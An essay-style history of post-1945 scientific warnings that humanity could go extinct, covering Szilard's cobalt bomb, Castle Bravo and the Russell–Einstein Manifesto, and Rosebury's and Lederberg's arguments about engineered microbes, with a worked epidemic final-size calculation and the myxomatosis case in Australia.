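# Early Ideas of Human Extinction by Microbes, Thinking Machines and Nanobots, and Which Gained Acceptance

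## What made human extinction seem possible to scientists, and what counts as acceptance?

Naturalists have known for about two centuries that species die out, but the idea that people might kill off their own species with something they had built dates mostly from after 1945. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. In the same period, a few scientists suggested that engineered microbes or machines more intelligent than their makers might do it instead, and others worked out how a machine could build a working copy of itself. In the 1980s, writers drew on that theory to warn of nanobots, molecule-sized machines that multiply until they have consumed the living world. Few colleagues accepted any of these ideas at the time, but many did accept that a thermonuclear war might kill everyone, so the nuclear case is the natural standard for judging the others.

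### Extinction, collapse and kill mechanisms

Old warnings often use "doom" and "annihilation" loosely, and the same word can refer to very different outcomes. In 1950 the world held roughly 2.5 billion people. A disaster that killed 99% of them would have been by far the worst event in history, and civilisation would have collapsed, with the loss of cities, states and industry. But humanity would not have become extinct, because the some 25 million survivors would have been plenty to carry on the species.

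To argue that humanity could go extinct, and not only that civilization could collapse, an author needs a kill mechanism, meaning a specific physical process by which every human being could die. The philosopher and historian Émile Torres (2023) points out in *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* that people live in Antarctica, Siberia, the middle of the Pacific and the Amazon rainforest. A process that kills everyone in London and Moscow may never reach them. So it helps to ask of any old warning what physical process was supposed to kill people and whether the author left any survivors.

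Sometimes it is impossible to tell whether a writer meant extinction. Two months after Hiroshima, an editorial writer in The Spectator (1945) warned that unless people could give up war altogether, humanity "will not long be in a position to ask itself any further questions". This could equally mean extinction, ruin or a rhetorical flourish. The writer described no process and gave no death toll, so the sentence cannot count as a claim that the species would die out.

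### Why the idea came late

Stories about the end of the world are very old, but in most of them somebody survives, on Earth or in an afterlife. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) distinguish these stories from the modern idea of extinction, which is absolute (nobody survives or returns) and naturalistic (it follows the ordinary laws of nature). They give four reasons why the modern idea took so long to appear.

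Scientists largely rejected the idea that any species could go extinct until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that certain elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Even then, most people thought humans stood apart from nature, and this belief stayed prominent at least until Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) placed humans among the other animals. Until the nineteenth century, nearly all ideas about the end of humanity also came from religious teaching about the last days. The second law of thermodynamics was the only mechanism scientists agreed could cause human extinction until the second half of the twentieth century.

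The four reasons do not carry equal weight for the period after 1945. Beard and Torres date the real start of an "Age of Atheism" to the 1960s, by which time physicists had been talking about extinction for a decade, so religion can hardly have held them back. People could also imagine extinction before then. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) already has a worldwide plague and a single survivor. By 1945, neither biology nor theology posed much of an obstacle to a scientist who wanted to argue that humanity might die out, but scientists lacked a process that their colleagues would agree could cause it.

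Physicists arrived at the second law of thermodynamics in the early 1850s. It implies that usable energy runs down. Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones until no differences are left, and a sun that has spent its heat leaves its planets frozen. In 1870 the American geologist Alexander Winchell described the last man looking out over an icebound Earth. This way of going extinct is physical, certain and inescapable, but it is also immensely far off (H. G. Wells sent his time traveller 30 million years ahead to see it), and nobody could cause, hasten or prevent it.

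### The atomic bomb and the forecast of collapse

The first human-made threat of extinction to be considered was a nuclear explosion igniting the Earth's atmosphere. Some scientists involved in the first nuclear tests worried that this might happen, but physicists soon dismissed the idea. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes this as the first scientific concern that nuclear weapons could end humanity. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had evidently heard something similar, because his *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) mentions a fear among the bomb's developers that it might destroy the whole planet.

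That article illustrates the difference between extinction and collapse well. Russell was working on it on 9 August 1945, three days after Hiroshima, and learned of the bombing of Nagasaki as he wrote. The Glasgow paper *Forward* published it on 18 August. Russell writes that "either we shall all perish", or people will have to acquire some common sense. Taken alone, that line reads as a prediction of extinction. But a paragraph later he says that a war in which both sides used atomic bombs would wipe out all large cities, along with laboratories and centres of government, and leave small farming communities living on local produce, as in the Dark Ages. He adds that these communities would presumably lack the skill and resources to make more bombs. In this account, the war destroys the industry needed to continue it, and some people survive.

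Torres considers the article typical of its time. People saw atomic bombs as far more powerful weapons for states to use against each other, and almost nobody connected them with human extinction. An anonymous army lieutenant told an Ohio newspaper in 1946 that he had no idea how the next war would be fought, but that soldiers in the one after it would use spears. Torres dates the change to 1954, and writes that before then commentators did not explicitly worry about nuclear weapons killing literally everyone.

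### Szilard's cobalt bomb

That last claim is wrong as stated. The evidence against it comes from the debate over the hydrogen bomb, which gets its energy from fusing light atoms, not from splitting heavy ones as the atomic bomb does.

In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission and was chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee explained that the bomb's explosive power had no built-in limit. Once a fission bomb could ignite the heavy hydrogen, a designer could make the explosion larger by adding more of it, and heavy hydrogen was cheap. Six members wrote that they were alarmed at the possible global effects of the radioactivity from "a few super bombs", and called a weapon of unlimited power an intolerable threat to the future of the human race. Enrico Fermi and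 Isidor Rabi, in a separate opinion, called it a danger to humanity as a whole. But the members also wrote of genocide and of large areas unfit for habitation, which fall short of extinction, and they did not work out how radioactivity would reach everyone.

Leo Szilard was one of the physicists who discovered that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, and in 1939 he helped to persuade the American government to take up atomic energy. On 26 February 1950 he joined three other scientists on an NBC radio programme, the University of Chicago Round Table. The programme's pamphlet, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), quotes in a footnote Albert Einstein's statement of two weeks earlier that a successful hydrogen bomb would make the "annihilation of any life on earth" technically possible, through radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere.

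On air, the physicist Hans Bethe suggested that neutrons from hydrogen bombs would turn part of the atmosphere into radioactive carbon-14, which lasts for about five thousand years, and that enough bombs might make life impossible. Szilard agreed but thought that it would take a very large number. He described a quicker method. Most natural elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons, so a designer could build a suitable element into the bomb to absorb those released by the explosion. If the product stayed radioactive for about five years, it would have time to drift around the world and settle as dust before its radioactivity faded. Szilard had calculated that it would take about fifty tons of neutrons, or five hundred tons of heavy hydrogen, "to kill everybody on earth".

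The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) published the transcript in April with a technical note by Szilard, who used cobalt as his example. Each radioactive atom would give off one or two penetrating gamma rays. If the material were spread evenly over the Earth's surface, a person exposed to it would receive around 10,000 roentgens (the unit of X-ray exposure then in use) by the time it decayed. A dose of 1,000 roentgens kills if received all at once, but a dose spread over years has to be larger, which is why the margin is wide. Szilard thought that a country like the United States could accumulate even 10,000 tons of heavy hydrogen within ten years without much strain, though the supply of the other element might be a limit. A cobalt atom weighs about 59 times as much as a neutron, so fifty tons of neutrons would require roughly 3,000 tons of cobalt. Spread over the whole planet, that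 is about six millionths of a gram per square metre.

He had also thought about why anyone would build such a weapon. A country about to lose a war could threaten to set it off, and its enemy would hardly dare to assume the threat was empty. The chemist Harrison Brown, who chaired the discussion, pointed out that because nobody knew how to steer the dust, it would be easier to kill everyone in the world than to kill only some people.

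The replies show how a scientific community treats a claim like this when it is new. David Lilienthal, who had just retired as head of the Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the four speakers as "oracles of annihilation" who spread hopelessness and might give the Russians ideas. Szilard fairly answered that Lilienthal had called the statements frightening but not untrue. In *The Hydrogen Bomb* (*Engineering and Science*, 1950), the physicist Robert Bacher conceded that some of the alarming statements described real physical possibilities, but he thought the events too improbable to consider seriously for the moment.

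James R. Arnold, of the University of Chicago, checked the physics. A newspaper story headlined *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report* gives his results. He found that a bomb that came close to killing everyone might be possible in five or ten years, at a cost of between $4 billion and $40 billion, and that cobalt was the only practical material for it. Despite the headline, he doubted that it could kill the human race "to the last man". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950), a comment on a *New York Times* article about the dispute, he doubted this because the explosion would leave some areas relatively uncontaminated. Szilard's figure assumes that the dust spreads evenly, and Arnold did not think it would. Whether the cobalt bomb could kill everyone or only cause mass death depends on that assumption.

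### Castle Bravo and the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Szilard's device would have to be built on purpose, but a hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive fallout widely without anyone intending it. The United States exploded the bomb on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. According to Torres, physicists had expected a yield of about six megatons (equivalent to six million tons of TNT) and got about fifteen. The fireball grew more than three miles wide and threw some ten million tons of pulverised coral, coated with radioactive material, into the air. The coral came down as white flakes over roughly 7,000 square miles of ocean, and some fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The crew had radiation sickness by evening, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, later died. Instruments detected traces of the fallout in Japan, Australia,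 India, the United States and parts of Europe.

Fallout was already known. *Experiment in Annihilation* (Laurents, 1954), published under a pseudonym for fear of McCarthyism, lists earlier signs such as fogged photographic film and radioactive rain. The scale was new, and the radioactivity now came as a by-product of an ordinary weapon. Two governments could fight for ordinary reasons and poison places that neither had aimed at.

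Traces of fallout in Australia show that the material travels, but not that it kills people there, let alone that it could cause extinction. An official American civil defence booklet of 1955, which Torres quotes, went no further than what the tests had demonstrated, which was that deadly fallout could travel nearly 200 miles on the wind. Russell went further. He ended a 1954 book with a warning about "the extermination of mankind", and on 23 December that year he read an essay called "Man's Peril" on BBC radio to six or seven million listeners. He told them that nobody knew how widely the lethal particles might spread, but that the best authorities were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely to put an end to the human race". He said a minority would die suddenly and the rest slowly, of disease.

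Russell received many letters, including one from the physicist Max Born, and set about turning the broadcast into a joint statement. He drafted it to be acceptable on both sides of the Iron Curtain, and he and Einstein agreed on a politically balanced list of names, according to *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, an account from McMaster University, whose archive holds Russell's papers. Einstein signed days before his death. Russell presented the text to reporters in London on 9 July 1955, and it eventually had eleven signatories, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). One of them was Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that radiation causes genetic mutations. In the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the signatories declared that nuclear weapons "threaten the continued existence of mankind". A conference of scientists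 at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, followed in 1957 and grew into a lasting organisation.

The wording became more cautious after the broadcast. "Quite likely" became "might quite possibly" in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), and the copy at the Nuclear Museum has the weaker "might possibly". The estimate for the largest bomb that could be built also fell, from 25,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb to 2,500 times. A text that eminent people have to sign may well need softer wording. The signatories agreed on a possibility, partly out of ignorance. The sentence that describes the authorities as unanimous begins with an admission that no one knows how far the particles would spread, and it does not name the authorities.

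Torres's date of 1954 is four years too late for the first public statement that nuclear weapons could kill everybody. By then Szilard had said so on national radio, and the *New York Times* had discussed it in a Sunday science column. Torres elsewhere makes the more careful claim that references to extinction were very rare before Castle Bravo and nearly everywhere after it. That fits better, though it is an impression from the archives and not a count. Beard and Bronson describe a gradual change that began with scientists during and just after the war. They note that the *Bulletin* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how near the world stands to destruction, to two minutes to midnight in 1953, before Bravo. But the clock measures catastrophe in general, so the move is weak evidence about extinction. The most defensible reading is that physicists had the idea, with numbers, by 1950, and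 that it won wide agreement in 1954 and 1955, once fallout had made extinction seem a likely accident of war and not just something a madman might attempt.

### Three levels of acceptance

The claim was made in 1950 but not accepted until 1955. A warning gains acceptance when people beyond the few who first made it agree that extinction could happen the way it describes, and the degree of acceptance can vary.

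| Level | What has happened | Evidence that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claim | One person, or a handful, asserts that a particular process could kill everyone | A signed article, lecture or interview that describes the process |
| Specialist uptake | A community of researchers takes the claim up as a problem to work on | Papers that check and correct one another; meetings or institutes devoted to the question |
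| Broad acceptance | Scientists at large, or official bodies, treat extinction by this route as possible | Joint statements with signatories from several fields; government assessments; surveys of a whole discipline |

Szilard's broadcast is one person's claim. Arnold's check of it is an early sign that specialists were taking up the idea, but a small one, since he was only one critic. The manifesto is evidence of broad acceptance because its signatories came from different fields and both sides of the Cold War, and they named both human extinction and a process that could cause it. It doesn't prove what scientists in general believed, because nobody polled them.

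A government can take a technology very seriously without accepting that it could end the species, so official documents need careful reading. The General Advisory Committee, an official body, wrote about the future of the human race, but in a secret report that gave no mechanism for extinction. The civil defence booklet of 1955 accepted the danger of fallout, but only to a distance of 200 miles. Even a strict law or ban is not evidence of acceptance if it rests on a lesser harm.

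An accepted claim can still be false. Torres thinks Russell and Einstein were right to worry, given the science of their day, but reports that the most recent studies suggest an all-out thermonuclear war would not kill everyone.

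## How were engineered microbes supposed to kill everyone, and who warned of it?

A microbe could kill everybody either by infecting them or by destroying something they need to live. The novel *Nordenholt's Million* (1923), which the chemist Alfred Walter Stewart published under the name J. J. Connington, is about the second kind of threat. As Beard and Torres summarise the plot, altered "denitrifying" bacteria make the food supply collapse, and a plutocrat sets up a refuge in Scotland. Denitrifying bacteria break down the nitrogen compounds that plants draw from the soil, so people starve without being infected. Being immune to disease or avoiding the sick doesn't protect them, but a well-stocked refuge can, and the novel has survivors.

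### Claims of the late 1940s

Most people who wrote about germs as weapons after 1945 had direct infection or poisoning in mind. The American, British and Canadian governments had worked on biological warfare (the hostile use of disease agents or poisons made by living things) during the Second World War. Rosebury (1949), a bacteriologist who had worked on the American project, describes in *Peace or Pestilence* how little the public knew about it. George Merck, the project's former director, published a short official account in January 1946, and the army then returned to strict secrecy.

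The press also reported rumours of germ weapons. Late in May 1946 the Associated Press carried a story about a germ spray that could wipe out large cities and entire crops, which congressmen had leaked after closed hearings on the navy's budget. The same afternoon the agency put out a second story saying that no such germ existed. Time's *Better than the Bomb* still said there was a "fair chance" that the congressmen's gossip was based on some well-hidden fact. In October 1947 an unnamed scientist at the United Nations said that he had seen a bottle with enough in it to kill half the people in the world, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Germ Warfare*.

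Ellis Zacharias, a retired American rear admiral, went further and warned of extinction. Time's *Alphabet of Destruction*, which introduces him as a man who likes to make people's flesh creep, quotes his warning of weapons "that could wipe out the last vestige of human, animal and vegetable life". But Zacharias was not a biologist, and his list of weapons included a supposed military use for cosmic rays. The magazine's summary does not explain how any of the weapons would kill everyone.

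Brock Chisholm, who had run the Canadian army's medical services and later became the first head of the World Health Organization, carried more authority. In a speech in May 1946, as Canada's deputy minister of health, he said that a third world war would "destroy most of the human race", according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Armed Forces Of World Regarded As Obsolete* (1946). On 13 October 1949 he told reporters in London that germ warfare had made the atomic bomb obsolete and had no known defence. If another war came, he said, "most of the human race would not survive", in the wording of The Press' *American Atom Secrets* (1949).

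Chisholm is also reputed to have said that a few ounces of a biological agent could kill everyone on Earth, but neither newspaper report contains that remark. On both occasions he said "most", which could still leave hundreds of millions of people alive.

### Why a count of lethal doses proves little

By March 1949, claims that an ounce or a bottle of some poison could kill vast numbers of people were common enough that the American secretary of defense, James Forrestal, answered them in public. These claims all divide a stock of poison by the amount that kills one person and report the result as a number of deaths. The same reasoning would show that a medium-sized reservoir could drown everybody on Earth. The result holds only if every person takes exactly one lethal dose.

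An article had said that an ounce of a certain poison could kill 200 million people. Forrestal replied that nobody could spread an ounce of anything in a way that would affect even a small percentage of that number, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Germ Warfare "Inaccurate Claims Made"* (1949). A similar claim appeared in January 1959, when a London newspaper announced that a pound of a newly "perfected" germ could depopulate the world. According to The Press' *'Death Germ' Reports* (1959), a British Medical Association spokesman found it "difficult to see" how, because the germ could not spread from one person to another.

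The geneticist Joshua Lederberg did more than any other scientist to link biological weapons with extinction, but even he rejected this kind of arithmetic. In 1970 he told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the international body negotiating arms treaties in Geneva, that the picture of a small case of toxin killing the whole human population implies that people would "line up for the slaughter".

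The spokesman's point about infection also shows why the count is no use for a contagious disease. An attacker has to deliver every dose of a toxin, but a contagious microbe multiplies inside its victims and travels with them, so the starting amount may hardly matter. The outcome depends on how many people each patient infects, how many of the infected die, and whether the disease reaches people who have little contact with the rest of the world. The press reports of the 1940s cover none of these factors, though any argument for extinction by microbes has to account for them.

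### Rosebury on the limits of germ warfare

Early in 1942 Rosebury could find no sign that anyone in the United States was seriously considering an enemy germ attack, so he and two colleagues wrote a ninety-page technical report on the subject from published sources alone. He took the danger seriously. *Peace or Pestilence* opens with an imaginary television bulletin that interrupts a baseball game to announce an epidemic in St Louis, with more than 4,000 dead in five days. Nobody knows where the disease came from, a congressman blames the Russians, and the army promises to retaliate with atomic and biological weapons if the congressman is right.

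A page later, Rosebury writes that such a war might set civilisation back by centuries, if not millennia. He adds that we may leave the world to the rats and the cockroaches or, if humanity is lucky, the peoples of Africa and southern Asia will have to build a new one. So he mentions extinction as one possible result of a war fought with every weapon available, but he does not attribute it to germs in particular.

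He is much stricter about what germs can do by themselves. He considers the Associated Press's two stories of 1946 and sides with the denial. Every parasite needs a host, he explains, and most are so well adapted to one kind of host that they cannot live in a very different one. None can attack anything close to all living things. This refutes Zacharias's claim about "human, animal and vegetable life", but it doesn't rule out human extinction, since a microbe that attacked only humans would be enough.

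Rosebury's other limit bears directly on human extinction. Living things vary, and so does the course of any infection. In nearly every outbreak some individuals escape because they never encounter the germ, encounter too little of it, or have some resistance, whether natural or from an earlier illness or a vaccine. In a laboratory, an experimenter can infect every animal in a group, but only by controlling the conditions, which no attacker could do in the field. Rosebury concludes that biological warfare "could never be absolute in its effects". It could not be expected to infect everyone in the target area, let alone kill them.

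The phrase "target area" shows that he was thinking of an attack by one country on part of another. He did not work through what would happen if the disease kept spreading after the attack and reached every continent. Variation among people would still protect some of them, so his conclusion probably holds. But he drew it from the germs known in the 1940s and could not say what biologists might make once they understood heredity in microbes.

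He also had a practical reason for insisting on the limits. Some competent bacteriologists dismissed biological warfare as unworkable, and he thought wild claims encouraged them. Exaggeration might help get a military budget through Congress, but it made the real danger harder to discuss.

### *Unless Peace Comes* and the "doomsday bug"

By the late 1960s biologists knew that genes are made of DNA and had learned to read the genetic code, and weapons forecasts began to take this into account. In 1968 sixteen scientists and scholars from six countries published *Unless Peace Comes*, a collection on future weapons. *Toward the Doomsday Bug*, a long Time article on chemical and biological warfare, opened with the book.

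The article's most sweeping prediction, from the book's chapter on turning nature into a weapon, is about a rocket that would break open the ozone layer, letting in ultraviolet light that would eventually kill all exposed life beneath the hole. The magazine ranks chemical and biological weapons as "only slightly less devastating". Its gravest claim about germs is that a handful of immunised saboteurs could infect entire nations with strange, drug-resistant diseases.

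The headline implies more than that. Time took the phrase "doomsday bug" from the British science writer Lord Ritchie-Calder, who used it for an ideal biological weapon. By his definition, the germ had to cause serious illness but did not have to kill anyone.

The article then turns to genetics. Salvador Luria, a bacteriologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared a Nobel Prize the following year, imagined a "diabolical individual" who might some day make a virus and threaten to release it unless the world did as he said. This is blackmail rather than a plan for extinction, since a blackmailer wants the world to go on existing. Time adds that few specialists worried about "such bizarre schemes", because they were busy enough defending against the weapons that already existed. The article seems more concerned with the number of countries that could acquire those weapons.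 Lederberg shared that worry and based his own case on it.

### Lederberg's argument

Lederberg was a Stanford professor who had won a Nobel Prize in 1958 for his research on bacterial genetics. He also wrote a newspaper column, and in August 1968 he used it twice to warn about biological weapons, first in *Swift Biological Advance Can Be Bent to Genocide* (Lederberg, 1968) and then in *The Infamous Black Death May Return to Haunt Us* (Lederberg, 1968). In the second column, he wrote that modern medicine could probably have contained the plague of the fourteenth century, but that any confidence in containing a microbe improved by human intelligence was "a delusion".

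Lederberg set out the full argument in a conference talk on 18 November 1969 and again on 2 December in a statement to a congressional subcommittee, titled *Biological Warfare and the Extinction of Man* (Lederberg, 1969). President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November, after Lederberg had written his text.

Lederberg starts by comparing biology with physics. He says that any pride he takes in his research turns to ashes when he thinks of its use in weapons, and that biologists are now roughly where the nuclear physicists were before the bomb. But nuclear weapons need advanced industry, so a few great powers had kept them to themselves long enough to build a system of deterrence, which he thinks made the world more stable. "Germ power will work just the other way", he writes, because it is cheap.

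He thought the chance of a great power launching a germ attack was "essentially negligible", given the existence of nuclear weapons. He feared instead that small countries and insurgents would get hold of germ weapons, or that a disease would escape by accident. American research made both more likely. He suggested that an adviser to some future Hitler would begin by planting spies in the laboratories of rich countries. A patient adviser would not need spies, because no security system holds back vital information for more than five to ten years. Staff change jobs, ships and documents fall into the wrong hands, and armed services leak secrets to win budget fights.

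Lederberg gives no evidence for his ten-year figure, but the history of the atomic bomb supports him. Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory he cites as a model of tight security, had Soviet informants on its staff, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the Americans.

He praises the people who ran the American and British laboratories and the safety methods they had published, but he says organisms had accidentally escaped from time to time and inevitably would again. Official secrecy made this worse, because doctors outside the laboratories might not recognise a disease nobody had told them about. He concludes that no one can be sure that weapons research will not one day start "a catastrophic world wide epidemic that ignores national boundaries".

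Rosebury's book gives figures on laboratory infections that Lederberg does not. It cites Merck's account, which mentioned about sixty infections among staff at Camp Detrick, the American army's research centre, and published technical reports, which described dozens of cases, many of them serious and none fatal. None of those reports describes an infection that grew into an epidemic outside the laboratory, a step on which Lederberg's argument depends.

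Lederberg told the subcommittee that molecular genetics undoubtedly pointed to the development of agents "against which no reasonable defense can be mounted". He thought no rational general would use one, since it might infect his own side, but that this risk would deter an insurgent or a blackmailer less. His worries reinforce one another. Advanced laboratories do the research because they have the money and curiosity, the results get out within a decade, and the weapon then reaches people who may not care where it spreads.

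### No laws of scaling

Lederberg's most original point is that deaths from germs cannot be predicted in the way that nuclear destruction can. "With nuclear weapons we can at least be confident of the laws of scaling", he says, meaning that a physicist can calculate the destruction of a target from simple measurements such as the energy released. The number of deaths from germs depends on who meets whom, who is immune, how quickly doctors respond and how the microbe changes as it spreads. Nobody can find the number by experiment either, because the only realistic test would put large populations at risk.

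He used this to argue that the weapons were useless to the United States, so it would lose nothing by giving them up. He compared continuing to develop them to arranging to sell hydrogen bombs at the supermarket. His argument seems sound as advice to a government that already had nuclear weapons.

The same point weakens Lederberg's title. Szilard could calculate how many tons of neutrons it would take to kill everybody, and Arnold could check the calculation and find the assumption it depended on. If biological weapons have no laws of scaling, nobody can do a similar calculation for an epidemic. An epidemic might die out in one city or spread around the world, and Lederberg had no way to show whether it would kill everyone.

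### What the title claims and what the text claims

The word "extinction" appears in the title of Lederberg's congressional statement but not in the text. He comes closest to it early on, when he says that the development of biological weapons puts "the very future of human life on earth in serious peril". Later he speaks of measures "to protect the species". But the event he describes is a catastrophic worldwide epidemic, and his example is the Black Death, which by his figures killed about a third of Europe's people and presumably as large a share of those in Asia and India. He warns of a "Black Death II". An epidemic on that scale would have killed more than a billion people in 1969 and left over two billion alive.

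An agent without a defence, meaning one for which doctors have no vaccine or cure, would also not necessarily kill everyone. Europeans had neither for the plague in 1348, yet most of them survived, either because they never caught it or because they recovered. Lederberg would have had to show that a microbe could reach every isolated community and kill everyone it infected. He does not attempt either, so he leaves Rosebury's argument from variation, made twenty years earlier, unanswered.

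Lederberg might have replied that he did not need to show that microbes could kill everyone. He could have argued that if nobody can put an upper limit on the damage, nobody can promise that anyone will survive, and a prudent government should stop the research. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto also reasons partly from ignorance, but it could cite fallout that instruments had already detected on several continents. Lederberg was discussing microbes that did not yet exist, and he called some of his expectations "speculations" that he hoped would prove false.

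The prospect of a billion deaths was enough to justify Lederberg's recommendations, even without the threat of extinction. He wanted the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of germ weapons in war. He also asked for a treaty against secret research, international laboratories to watch for dangerous organisms, and better public health in poor countries. Stanford's medical alumni magazine printed his statement under the title *Biological Warfare and the Extinction of Man*, and readers who saw only the title would have thought he was claiming much more than he was.

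Lederberg made almost the same case in his November 1969 talk, published as *Technology and Peace* (Lederberg, 1971) with the phrase about extinction as a heading. In this version he calls biological warfare "a unique peril to world peace" because of contagion, and he uses the slightly milder "possibilities" where the congressional statement has "expectations". The book prints the talk only "substantially as delivered", so it is unclear whether he chose the milder word for his first audience or when he prepared the text for publication.

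### The Geneva address

Lederberg spoke most explicitly about extinction in Geneva on 5 August 1970. He told the diplomats that molecular biology might lead to an arms race whose aim could well become "the most efficient means" of removing humans from the planet. As a student of evolution, he told them, he knew that humanity had no guaranteed place on Earth. He said infestations had wiped out the American chestnut and the European grapevine, and people might now add threats of their own invention to such natural ones.

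This statement is stronger than anything in the text he gave to Congress, but it doesn't further explain how microbes could kill everyone. It concerns what countries in an arms race might come to aim for, and he had already argued that no rational military planner would want a weapon that could also harm its owner. The examples from botany show collapse rather than extinction. Blight killed nearly all full-grown American chestnuts, but old roots still send up shoots. The European grapevine survives because growers grafted it onto American roots that resist the pest.

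Lederberg noted in the address that Har Gobind Khorana had recently assembled a small gene chemically, in a small laboratory and on a budget that was tiny by military standards. He predicted that chemists would make small viruses the same way within ten years, and that biologists would then be able to design viruses in fine detail. He said this shortly before the first recombinant DNA experiments, in which researchers joined DNA from different sources. He also warned that an attack might get out of hand because viruses evolve. An attacker could release a virus believing it would not spread from person to person, only for it to begin doing so.

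He had told Congress that the Black Death was "the immediate consequence" of germ warfare, because a besieging army had thrown infected corpses into a Genoese port in the Crimea and the survivors had sailed home. In Geneva he told the story more carefully, adding that the disease would almost surely have reached Europe sooner or later. He had known this all along, since his column of August 1968 credits the point to a medical historian. The point matters because the Black Death was his only precedent for a man-made pandemic. If the plague was coming anyway, the siege shows that people tried to use disease as a weapon but is little evidence of how many extra deaths they caused.

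In 1971, *American Scientist* published a shortened version of the address as *Biological Warfare*. In it, Lederberg still warns of agents with no credible defence and says that scientists find it very difficult to predict the course of a large epidemic. The magazine cut the autobiographical opening, which included the sentence about removing humans from the planet and the references to the chestnut and the grapevine, so their absence does not show that he had changed his mind.

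The shortened version does warn about crops. New varieties of wheat and rice had raised harvests in poor countries, but vast regions now depended on a few specialised strains that a single plant disease, natural or artificial, could destroy. This is as close as Lederberg came to the plot of *Nordenholt's Million*, though he was thinking of famine in particular countries and did not suggest that the whole world would starve.

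## Why did most biologists and governments not adopt the extinction claim about microbes?

Most biologists who studied germ weapons between 1945 and 1975 thought them very dangerous, and in 1972 governments agreed to ban them. Hardly anyone in either group claimed that microbes could cause human extinction. Lederberg came closest, by arguing that nobody could set an upper limit on the damage from a man-made epidemic. But an epidemic usually ends before it has infected everyone, because too few people are left who can catch it, and a method for estimating how many people would escape infection had existed since the 1920s.

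### How many people an epidemic misses

In 1927 the chemist William Kermack and the physician Anderson McKendrick published a mathematical theory of epidemics. It depends on what epidemiologists now call the basic reproduction number, or R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. As an epidemic grows, more of the people each patient meets have already had the disease. Eventually each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and the epidemic ends before everyone has caught the disease.

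The final-size equation gives the share of the population, z, that catches the disease before this happens:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Each patient has on average R0 contacts close enough to pass on the disease, and these are spread at random over the whole population, including people who have already been ill. If a share z of the population becomes infected, the average person receives R0 × z of these contacts. Because the contacts are random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0 z). The people who receive none are the share 1 − z who escape infection, so exp(−R0 z) equals 1 − z.

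For a disease with an R0 of 5, roughly the figure for smallpox, the equation is easiest to solve by guessing, because z appears on both sides. A guess of 0.99 on the right-hand side gives 0.9929 on the left, and putting that back in gives 0.9930, after which the answer stops changing. So 99.3% of people catch the disease and 0.7% never do. In the world of about 1970, with 3.6 billion people, that 0.7% would be about 25 million. If the disease killed 99% of the people it infected, a far higher share than smallpox ever did, another 36 million would survive infection.

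The number of people who escape infection falls quickly as R0 rises, from about 160,000 at an R0 of 10 to about 1,100 at an R0 of 15, which is within the range usually given for measles. In theory, then, a sufficiently contagious disease could infect almost everyone.

The equation's assumptions make it hard to use for predicting a real epidemic. It assumes that a herder in Siberia is as likely to meet a given patient as the patient's neighbour is. Real populations do not mix so evenly, and people avoid each other once their neighbours start dying, so more people would escape infection than the equation predicts, probably many more when R0 is high. But the equation also assumes a single outbreak that leaves survivors immune, which errs in the other direction. A microbe that lived on in animals, or that an attacker kept releasing, could later infect people it had missed.

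For these reasons the equation cannot rule out extinction by disease, but it does show that the conditions for it are very hard to meet. A microbe would have to spread at least as easily as measles, kill practically everyone who caught it, and still reach people who live apart from the rest of the world. Rosebury had made much the same point in words when he wrote that some individuals escape nearly every outbreak.

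### The rabbits of Australia

In the 1950s biologists watched the myxoma virus spread through Australia and kill nearly every European rabbit it infected. The rabbits had overrun the country after settlers released a small group of wild ones in 1859. The virus comes from a South American relative of the rabbit, in which it causes little more than a harmless lump on the skin. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal, so Australians hoped to use it to control them.

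The first field releases of myxoma virus failed. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, the early trial sites were in very dry country without the mosquitoes that carry the virus between rabbits, so the disease hardly spread, even though it killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Researchers moved the trials to wetter districts. In December 1950 the virus escaped from one or more sites in the Murray Valley and crossed much of south-eastern Australia in a single summer. Within five years it had reached the rabbit's whole Australian range.

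Frank Fenner, an Australian virologist, and his colleagues followed the disease from the beginning, collecting virus from the field year after year and testing how many laboratory rabbits each sample killed. The strain the Australians had released killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Within two years, slightly milder strains, which killed 90–99%, had become dominant in the wild. A rabbit that takes longer to die gives mosquitoes more time to bite it and carry the virus away, so the milder strains spread more than the deadlier one, even though the Australians kept releasing highly lethal virus. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* reports that most of the milder strains that replaced the original killed 70–95%.

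The rabbits also became more resistant. After each annual outbreak, Fenner's group infected young wild rabbits with a standard, weakened strain and found that fewer of them died than before. In the best-known series, from Lake Urana in New South Wales, the share dying fell from about 90% to less than a third over seven outbreaks. Resistance kept growing after that. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* notes that when researchers infected wild rabbits with the original strain in the 1990s, most of them recovered.

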